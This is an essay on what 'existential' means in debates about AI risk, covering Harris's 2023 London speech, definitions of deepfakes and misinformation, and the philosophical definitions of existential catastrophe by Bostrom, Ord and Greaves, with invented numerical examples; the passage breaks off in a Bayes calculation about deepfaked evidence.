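# Deepfakes, Misinformation and the Meaning of "Existential" in AI Debates

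## What people mean when they call an AI threat existential

Politicians, trade unions, campaigners and researchers use the word "existential" in two senses when they describe dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). In the strict sense, used by philosophers and AI safety researchers, a risk is existential only if it could lead to human extinction or otherwise permanently destroy most of the value or potential of humanity's future. In the loose sense, an existential threat endangers the survival of something smaller, such as a livelihood, an industry or a democracy, or is simply very grave. A union leader who calls AI existential for a trade may therefore agree on all the facts with a philosopher who denies that fake videos are existential.

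### Kamala Harris's speech in London

Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, used both senses within a few sentences of a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the White House transcript, she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger "the lives of millions". She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She then turned to harms AI was already causing, which "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm cost him his health plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs, or for a young father's family when biased facial recognition put him wrongly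 in prison. She asked the same about democracy when a flood of AI-enabled false information left people unable to tell fact from fiction.

Each of these questions contains the word "for", and what follows it matters more than the adjective "existential". The referent of "existential", the thing whose existence the speaker thinks is at stake, changes from humanity to a man, a woman, a family and a system of government. Without a referent the word is incomplete, as "taller" is until we know than whom.

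Even when it is clear who or what is threatened, it is not always clear what ceasing to exist would mean. The elderly man could die from lack of treatment, so "existential" may be literal in his case. The woman may have good reason to fear for her life, but the photographs themselves endanger her reputation, her work and her peace of mind. The prisoner's family would go on living, though perhaps no longer as one household. Democracy can end in one country while it continues in another, and countries have lost it and later regained it.

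Harris's opening examples don't fit the strict sense very well either. Millions of deaths would be horrific, but most of the world's roughly eight billion people would survive. A danger of that size is usually called a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm that need not be permanent or global. A White House official used that word in a background note for reporters, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), which said one aim of the speech was to cover everything from "potentially catastrophic risks" to bias, discrimination and misinformation.

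Harris's two uses of "existential" do not contradict each other once it is clear whose existence is threatened, since a threat can be existential for one man and not for humanity. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. She did not say that these harms were equal in size, and one can accept her conclusion without thinking they are. Retellings soon left out who or what was threatened, though. The American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*, a press round-up, lists the New York Times headline as "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The Washington Examiner reported that the Republican National Committee circulated a clip of the line about democracy. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) called the speech "impressively rubbish" and described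 AI as possibly "the gravest existential threat" without saying to what.

### The political phrase "existential threat"

Harris was using a phrase that politicians had applied for years to matters unrelated to AI. The adjective is much older. Merriam-Webster's *existential* entry defines it as "of, relating to, or affirming existence" and dates its first known use to 1656. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), which follows the Oxford English Dictionary, starts later, with the 1693 English translation of a student essay by Thomas Barlow on whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable.

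In the twentieth century, "existential" took on a further meaning from existentialism, the philosophy of Karl Jaspers, Jean-Paul Sartre and others, which focuses on individuals as free and responsible for what they become. An "existential crisis" in this sense is a crisis of meaning or identity and need not threaten anyone's survival. Merriam-Webster's lexicographers date "existential threat" to the 1960s, but their example in *Trending* (2020) still uses the philosophical sense. It comes from a 1967 Florida newspaper, in which a clergyman spoke of women who question the meaning of existence as they enter their thirties. In 2020 the environmental magazine Grist, drawing on the Oxford English Dictionary, dated the present meaning, a danger to something's existence, to the late twentieth century. This later meaning became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

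The thing under threat was often a state. Arms Control Today's *The United States, Israel, and Iran* describes the claim that Iran is an existential threat to Israel as a "mantra" of virtually all Israeli leaders and defence officials, and says much of the US security establishment had adopted it. When the television interviewer Charlie Gibson asked Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president, whether a nuclear Iran posed such a threat to Israel, a New York Times critic found the wording supercilious, as though Israel were the land of Sartre. My Jewish Learning's *Sartre, Not Sabras* (2008) replied that anyone who read newspaper stories about Israel knew the term, which "could hardly be more commonplace".

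American officials also called terrorism an existential threat to the United States, with less reason. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism poses no existential threat to America. We must stop pretending otherwise*, trace the claim to the fear that followed the 2001 attacks. In 2008 Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, called it a "significant existential" threat, a phrase they mock for implying that some existential threats are insignificant. Joe Biden and Barack Obama did not say publicly that terrorists posed no existential threat to the country until late 2014 and early 2015. Mueller and Stewart argue that the claim is harmful as well as false, because people who accept that a threat is existential stop asking whether a security measure is worth its cost and are unlikely to be persuaded by any defence of civil liberties.

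Other critics focused on who or what was threatened. In *Existential threat* (2015), The Spectator's language columnist accepted the phrase where the context named a victim, such as Britain or Islam, but asked whose existence was at stake in "the existential threat of global warming". The columnist concluded that the phrase had come to mean no more than "deadly threat" there. Steve Saideman, a professor of international affairs at Carleton University in Canada, argued that climate change might be an existential threat to a low-lying island country such as the Maldives but is not one to the United States or Canada. Whether the label fits the same global process therefore depends on the country in question.

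Climate change is also where the strict and loose senses first clashed in front of a large audience. Bernie Sanders called it an existential threat in a Democratic primary debate in October 2019, and a fact-checking organisation corrected him because scientists do not expect it to "obliterate all people on the planet". Many Twitter users thought the correction absurdly pedantic. Grist then asked its Twitter followers what the phrase meant when applied to climate change. About half of some 240 respondents took it to mean that humans could be wiped out, a quarter that the way people live would change, and a smaller group took it as a buzzword showing that the speaker was serious about the issue. Grist called the poll wildly unscientific, and its percentages are worth little, but it does show that people can understand the phrase quite differently. When Harris herself used the phrase about climate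 change in the vice-presidential debate of 7 October 2020, Merriam-Webster recorded an 8,000 per cent rise in lookups of "existential".

AI has been called an existential threat both to humanity and to a single profession. *Elon Musk Fears A.I.* (Leaf, 2017) reports that Musk suggested in 2014 that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". An essay excerpted by Hot Air (2017) cited Musk's warning along with one from doctors who saw AI as an existential threat to human radiologists, because software might replace them. The essayist also found the phrase applied to taxi services, American football and the Republican Party, and remarked that anything that can end can be matched with something that might hasten its end. In June 2026, Erik Davis's *Existential* (Burning Shore, 2026) cited a newspaper columnist who considered cosmetic surgery an existential threat to the art of acting.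 Peter Funt's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* mentions a headline about the existential crisis of French dressing.

The loose sense is still not a mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, when the political phrase was already in circulation, so people who speak of an existential threat to a state or a trade are not misusing his term. The dictionary definition mentions existence without specifying whose. In *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (Oxford University Press, 2024), a linguist whose philosopher friend had complained about the newer usage compared it with changes in the use of "theory" and "deconstruction", which specialists also wish other people would use more carefully, and saw no cause for concern. That seems right about English, but it does not answer the complaint from Mueller and Stewart, who understood the phrase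 and thought it false of terrorism. Nor does it answer the Spectator's complaint, since a claim with no referent is hard to check.

### Deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted in 2017, according to E-International Relations, whose survey of definitions shows that they differ widely. The Oxford English Dictionary adds that the purpose is often malicious, while Merriam-Webster's definition omits motive. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers only intimate depictions of identifiable people, under the term "digital forgery". The European Union's AI Act also covers objects, places and events that would falsely appear authentic, so an AI-made picture of a fire at a real power station could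 count as a deepfake under the Act even with nobody in it.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motives of those who spread it. When someone spreads it to deceive, it is disinformation. The same false video can be disinformation when its creator posts it but not when someone who believes it forwards it.

Deepfakes and disinformation overlap only in part. During India's 2024 election, politicians used deepfake technology to address voters in languages they do not speak, which spread their message without necessarily lying about it. A false rumour in plain text is disinformation with no deepfake in it. The distinction also applies to Harris's examples. Explicit fake photographs can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake, whereas the flood of false information damages democracy by changing what people believe or stop believing. E-International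 Relations describes the philosopher Don Fallis's argument about this loss of belief, which is that if anyone can forge visual evidence, people lose one of their best ways of learning about the world. The threat in that case is to a capacity for knowledge, which is another referent.

Sometimes "existential" describes a mood rather than a threat to survival. Davis noticed that the New York Times ran a profile of Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, in print as "The Existential Dread of a Deepfake Expert". The online headline was about Farid no longer trusting his own eyes. The print headline uses "existential" in the existentialists' sense, for a feeling of anxiety and despair, but a reader skimming it could easily think an expert had judged deepfakes to be a threat to humanity.

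### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known public warning about AI uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", like preventing nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a longer list of proposals "dilutes the message" and that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies.

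Nobody could take "extinction" in this sentence to mean the end of a profession or a political party. The word is also narrower than "existential" in its strict sense, which includes permanent losses that leave people alive. Journalists and policy writers switched between the two words anyway. Roose's article opens with industry leaders warning of "an existential threat to humanity". Two years later, the Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quoted the statement as an expression of concern about existential risk. It used that term for dangers "spanning from loss of control to extinction" and contrasted them with AI harms that seemed more urgent.

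The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) separates misinformation from existential threats. In it, Hendrycks lists misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment among the "immediate" risks of AI, and says that industry and governments must "also" confront the possibility that future systems threaten human existence. Five months later in London, Harris called the immediate harms existential as well. The two could have agreed on a list of dangers and still disagreed about which ones to call existential.

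Do people regard deepfakes and misinformation as existential threats, and if so, threats to the existence of what? That is a question of fact. What the word "existential" should mean is a question about language, and answering one question does not settle the other.

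## How philosophers define existential catastrophe

Whether a deepfake could be existential in the strict sense depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several. They agree that an existential catastrophe is a possible event and an existential risk is the chance of such an event. Writers often confuse the two. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, cites a model of pandemics in which each outbreak had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Since any global pandemic carries at least some tiny risk of extinction, the modellers presumably meant the chance of extinction itself. The difference matters for false information, which might add to the risk of a catastrophe without being one.

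### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of those people would suffer. His grid has six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

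A harm is endurable if its victims can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or permanently prevents them from living anything like the life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples of terminal harms to a single person include death, severe and permanent brain injury, and life imprisonment.

Several of Kamala Harris's examples fit elsewhere in the grid. The elderly man who loses his health plan may face a personal terminal risk, as would the wrongly imprisoned father if his sentence were for life. A democracy could suffer terminal harm at the local scale if its people never restored it. Some risks that people loosely call existential are therefore terminal, like Bostrom's existential risks, but personal or local rather than global.

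Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He deliberately set a high threshold. He counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity, though horrible and terminal for the peoples it persecuted, because humanity could eventually recover. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, reproduces a later version of the grid, from 2008, in which the widest scope includes everyone now alive and every generation that could ever exist.

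Bostrom defines existential risk by the probability people have reason to assign to a catastrophe at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew then.

The concept of existential catastrophe has included slow catastrophes from the beginning. Sudden extinction, which Bostrom called a "bang", is only one of his four types. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a condition with capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", a posthuman world comes about but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

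In 2013 Bostrom revised the wording. An existential risk now had to threaten either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its capacity for "desirable future development". "Premature" allows for the fact that no species lasts for ever, and "desirable" makes clear that more development is not automatically good.

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition of existential risks to those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation. A new dark age that eventually ended would not, however terrible it was. Ord also includes what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

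In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. He also counts what humanity could do for animals and other non-human life as part of the potential at stake. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons.

An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. If humanity's potential is far greater than its present condition, permanently freezing that condition would count as one. Ord compares this with parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do long-term damage. His "desired dystopias", worlds that people enter willingly, include some where people never recognise a serious harm or injustice. Everyone in such a world permanently holds a false belief. This is the closest outcome to misinformation that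 these definitions cover, but describing it doesn't explain how a society might get there.

### From extinction to lost value

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a series of definitions, starting with the simplest, which is the extinction of the human species. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe is certain, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity even if it lasts as long as physics allows. The definition must therefore specify premature extinction.

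The word "species" is also a problem, because our descendants could evolve into what biologists would call a new species, and that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, adds that replacement by another species, or even by AI, need not be a catastrophe if the successors were as intelligent and as capable of feeling as we are. Nor would people have suffered an existential catastrophe if they left a ruined Earth for equally good lives on other planets. A better definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It specifies "Earth-originating" because the survival of unrelated aliens elsewhere would not make up for the loss.

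Greaves thinks this version is still too narrow. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small number of survivors might live at subsistence level for the rest of human history. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed, even if it doesn't bring extinction any closer. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example in which an extinction-only definition can also misdate the disaster. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. On the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage.

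Philosophers could instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition covers the regime and the subsistence world, but whether an event qualifies depends on what happens afterward. Shortly after a global takeover, nobody could be sure whether it had been an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship might fall the following year.

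A trivial act can also count as an existential catastrophe in hindsight. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born, and a century later one of the resulting people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. By this definition, helping the person across the road was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little strange but not absurd, since refusing to help was just as likely to have the same effect, and so nobody has a reason to stop helping pedestrians. The same reasoning would apply to any silly doctored video that delayed someone for a minute.

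In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that avoids this problem. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large share of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Helping a pedestrian doesn't noticeably shift this average, whereas a seemingly permanent dictatorship lowers it at once, even if the dictatorship later falls.

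### The formula and a worked example

Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. Take an event C. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future before C, E(C) for its expected value given C, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

The left side is the value that would be lost if C happened. The bracket on the right is the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately, which Greaves uses to measure everything that depends on humanity having a future. Because this measure is a difference, nobody has to decide where zero lies on the scale of value. It also leaves out whatever would be just as good without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

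The threshold α is the fraction of the future's value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable. She admits that any figure is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks this is appropriate because the concept is equally vague.

In an example with invented numbers, the expected value of the future is 100, its value after immediate extinction is 0, and α is 50%. An event is then an existential catastrophe only if it lowers the expected value by more than 50 points.

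| Invented event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake swings one national election | 99.9 | 0.1% | No |
| A fake raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 11% | about 98.9 | about 1.1% | No |
| A permanent dictatorship takes over the world | 5 | 95% | Yes |

The figure of 98.9 is based on the value of the future if humanity survives. If the future is worth 100 on average with a 10% chance of extinction, that value must be about 111.1, because 90% of 111.1 is 100. If the fake lowers the chance of survival to 89%, the average falls to 89% of 111.1, or about 98.9. The loss is slightly more than one point because the fake removes one ninetieth of humanity's chance of survival.

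That fake would add to existential risk without being an existential catastrophe, which makes it a risk factor. To pass the test by itself, it would have to raise the chance of extinction from 10% to above 55%, or above 91% if α were 90%. Making it would still be terrible, because one extra percentage point of extinction risk for some eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting later generations.

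Anyone using the formula has to estimate the numbers that go into it. Someone who believed that the deepfaked election would decide whether two nuclear powers went to war would put the loss well above 0.1. Both sides could accept the same definition while disagreeing about politics and nuclear weapons.

### When people discover a catastrophe

Greaves argues that the obvious way to interpret E(C), conditioning on C, can confuse a catastrophe with the discovery of one. Conditioning on C means working out how promising the future looks to someone who has just learned of C. She illustrates the confusion with an invented case, secret lock-in.

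A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. At first, only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has already made its rule permanent, but later the rest of humanity finds out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the discovery people gave the resistance an 80% chance of success, and that the future is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected value on their evidence was 80. It falls to nearly nothing when they learn the truth, so conditioning expected value on people's evidence makes the discovery itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and that people have only now learned of it.

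She therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the event would cause. Finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent. If it was vulnerable before people saw the evidence, it would still be vulnerable afterwards, so the 80% does not change and the discovery counts as no loss. Oddly, in most of the possible worlds that the calculation now covers, people have seen convincing but misleading evidence of a permanent dictatorship, such as a forged recording of the dictators.

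The same distinction applies to smaller losses. A study showing that public trust had collapsed would be evidence of harm already done. It would add to that harm only if reading it made people trust each other even less.

Greaves doesn't claim that this matters much in practice, because nobody would waste resources trying to prevent the discovery. Her preferred method also has difficulty with catastrophes that people already know about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 people's evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and it no longer seems to count as a catastrophe. One solution is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened.

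Another solution is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows. Greaves cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two, which seems to describe the situation and not just his state of mind. But objective chances depend on the science used to describe the world, and it is unclear whether the right science here would be psychology, political science or something else. So she hesitantly stays with probabilities based on evidence.

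### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, not lost expected value. "Potential" could naturally mean the best future still possible for us. Greaves points out that, on this reading, hardly anything would be an existential catastrophe, because almost no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity.

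Her more realistic case is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, even though the regime will almost certainly last until extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems wrong to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But it also seems wrong not to call it one, because we have the same reasons to prevent the takeover whether or not humanity escapes.

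Defining existential catastrophe by expected value allows for degrees of loss. In the invented example, suppose the dictatorship's remaining 5 points come entirely from a 5% chance of escape to a future worth 100. The takeover removes 95 points of expected value. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the last 5 points are lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second existential catastrophe because it removes all the value that was left. They would call an escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

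Ord also considered defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves objects that this would exclude many of the cases people worry about, such as a permanent tyranny, which is a catastrophe precisely because humanity won't act wisely. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She finds it useful to set aside enormous losses that have no lasting effects. For example, a sadist might create an astronomical number of people in this century, torture them all, and die. With enough victims, the loss could equal that of extinction, though life after 2200 would go on as before.

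### Whose values count

All of these definitions, except those based on extinction alone, require a view about what makes a future good. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field has mostly relied on one unusual set of views, which it calls the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in becoming more than human, with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. It also includes strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

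Cremer and Kemp find these views in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as a type of existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of equitable, sustainable life without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but argue that a small group should not decide alone which risks the whole world ought to take.

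Later definitions avoid naming a favoured future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" is whatever we care about, and Greaves's formula works with any scale of value. Cremer and Kemp reply that an abstract word can hide its user's assumptions, and note how much attention Ord's last chapter gives to expansion into space. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is.

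This seems right, though it matters more for some cases than for others. Hardly any system of values would make one swung election as bad as extinction. A comfortable, peaceful world whose inhabitants will be deceived about most important things forever is less clear-cut. Someone who values only pleasant experience might see little loss, while someone who values knowledge or self-government for its own sake might think that more than half of what mattered had gone. The two could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

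Philosophers disagree even about whether extinction would be bad. On a total view, the loss of all future happiness is enormous. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is less clear who is worse off for never having been born. Others give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think that animals would be better off without us. The New York Review of Books notes that Ord, when younger, sometimes took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all. The reviewer was not persuaded by his later position, and complained that Ord doesn't fully explain why the end of humanity should matter to people alive now.

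The formula gives strange results for anyone who doubts that extinction would be very bad. Suppose such a person thinks painless extinction would lower the value of the future only from 100 to 99.9. Half of that loss is 0.05, so the deepfake that swung one election, which lowered the value by 0.1, would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognises that her definition picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. People who reject that assumption could still worry about permanent tyranny, but they would need a benchmark other than extinction.

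Another problem is that the thresholds are vague. Ord deliberately leaves his open, saying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Cremer and Kemp ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable the event must be before anyone treats it as a serious risk. Greaves's α puts a number on severity, but what counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on the number chosen. A regime that left 30 of the original 100 points would count if α were 50% but not if it were 90%.

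Cremer and Kemp would rather have scientists study what causes global catastrophes and human extinction, and have philosophers debate separately whether extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth preserving. This split is useful because people with very different values can usually agree on whether a species still exists. However, a permanent world dictatorship would have to be discussed as a separate topic.

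### Whether the strict sense is about existence

According to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord maintains that existential risk "means exactly what it says". Greaves is less sure, and in a footnote she expresses some sympathy with the objection that many of the cases are "not obviously about the existence of anything". People under a permanent dictatorship still exist, and so does their civilisation. She says philosophers would ideally use another word for the broader concept, but she keeps "existential" for continuity with earlier work. She also suggests that the term might be defended on the grounds that the existence of a flourishing future for humanity is at stake.

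If that is what may cease to exist, the strict sense is literal again. But the loose sense can be made literal in the same way. A union leader can say that a trade may cease to exist, and Harris can say that a democracy may. Philosophers who object to it therefore have a better argument in the size and permanence of the loss, because the word's literal meaning doesn't rule out the loose sense.

The mismatch also causes confusion. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, since everyone understands the term. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement did so.

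### Global catastrophic risk

Researchers use the term "global catastrophe" for disasters that are worldwide but not necessarily permanent. According to the publisher's description of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), such events have the potential for death and destruction on a global scale, and wars and plagues have caused both more than once. Cremer and Kemp report that definitions vary but tend to focus on the number of deaths, for example a tenth of the world's population, and that most include the Black Death. A tenth of today's population is about 800 million people, so even the attacks in Harris's speech that could endanger "the lives of millions" might fall short.

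Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on what happens afterwards as well as on how many people die. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars. One kills 99% of the world's population and leaves the survivors in a dark age that could last centuries. The other kills everyone. Parfit thought the loss in going from 99% to 100% was far greater than the loss in going from peace to 99%, because extinction ends human history. If the survivors of the first war eventually rebuilt, that war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, even though it killed nearly eight billion people.

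Many people find that result hard to accept. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, says that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so treated mass suffering that humanity survives as a lesser category. Bostrom wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. But he also wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

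Cremer and Kemp say that the field treats every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk. This is not true if catastrophes are measured by deaths, because a willingly chosen dystopia or a permanent halt to progress might kill nobody and still destroy most of humanity's potential in Ord's sense. A harm can therefore be existential without being what most people would picture as a global catastrophe. A world of permanent, peaceful deception could count as existential only in this way.

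They object mainly that nobody knows enough to distinguish the two. They argue that whether a single global disaster can permanently change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history, and that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. They would ask how much a given hazard raises the likelihood of extinction in the world as it is, and by what plausible route, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk.

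## Whether false information could lead to an existential catastrophe

False information kills nobody directly. It can contribute to an existential catastrophe only through what people do because they believe it, or fail to do because they no longer know what to believe. That makes it at most a risk factor. In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a risk factor's contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

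contribution = P(catastrophe, with the factor at today's level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest achievable level)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew that no such war would happen. He put the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes between one and two percentage points, even though humanity would probably recover from most such wars. A similar estimate for false information would compare the present world with one where people can readily tell true claims from false ones. How much safer that world would be depends on how a false belief could lead to a permanent loss.

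### Failing to agree in a crisis

One possibility is that a society which cannot agree on the facts mishandles a danger it could have survived. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call the relevant capacity epistemic security. A society has it if it can reliably fend off threats to the way it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. The argument has five steps:

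1. False claims, convincing fakes and accusations of fakery make it harder to tell which sources are reliable.
2. People lose trust in experts and officials and rely more on their own group.
3. In a crisis, groups act on conflicting beliefs, and officials struggle to find out what is happening or to get instructions across.
4. A danger that a coordinated society could have contained gets out of control.
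5. The danger causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger illustrates the breakdown with a text message warning of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The recipient has seen clips of leaders making threats, but also knows that many social media accounts are bots, and suspects that the warning is fake. People can also panic when there is no danger. In 2017, two men shouting at each other on an Underground platform set off a stampede at Oxford Circus in London, and false reports on Twitter of gunfire made it worse.

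During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origins of the virus made a unified response harder, according to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising along with the risks it faces. A population that coordinates just well enough to get through COVID-19 might fail against an engineered virus that spreads as fast and kills half the people it infects. If she is right, a society can fall below the level it needs even if its information gets no worse, so evidence that deepfakes have so far changed few minds would not refute the argument.

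Seger has since worked with other experts on what such failures might look like. In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 people from industry, universities and government to develop four imaginary crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one, a bank run. In this scenario, hostile states gradually spread exaggerated stories about British banks. When small but real thefts from accounts come to light, people take them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic until the banks' systems can't cope with the withdrawals. One bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public sees as proof that the banks are collapsing. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw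 money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

A bank run shows how a false belief can become true because people act on it, but countries recover from bank runs. The other three scenarios are a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system that can no longer verify evidence, and a foreign power that uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage. All of them would be disasters for Britain but would not permanently damage humanity's future.

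The last two steps are therefore the weakest. Misinformation made COVID-19 harder to control, but the disease never came close to ending civilisation. If a virus were deadly enough to do so, people would see their neighbours dying, and online doubt could not hide that for long. The argument is stronger for dangerous AI, because there might be no deaths to see beforehand. Governments would have to act on technical evidence that few voters can check and that companies with money at stake dispute. In either case, the virus or the AI system would make the catastrophe permanent, while the false beliefs would only remove a defence against it.

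### What deepfakes do to evidence

Philosophers also disagree about how much harder it is to identify reliable sources because of deepfakes. Don Fallis argues in "The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes" (2021) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. A video carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it didn't. Deepfakes make it easier to produce the same video when the event didn't happen, so the video carries less information.

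Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will surface. If the minister is innocent and convincing fakes are very hard to make, the chance of such a video is only 0.1%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, a voter who sees the video should now be about 96% confident of the bribe:

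(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96

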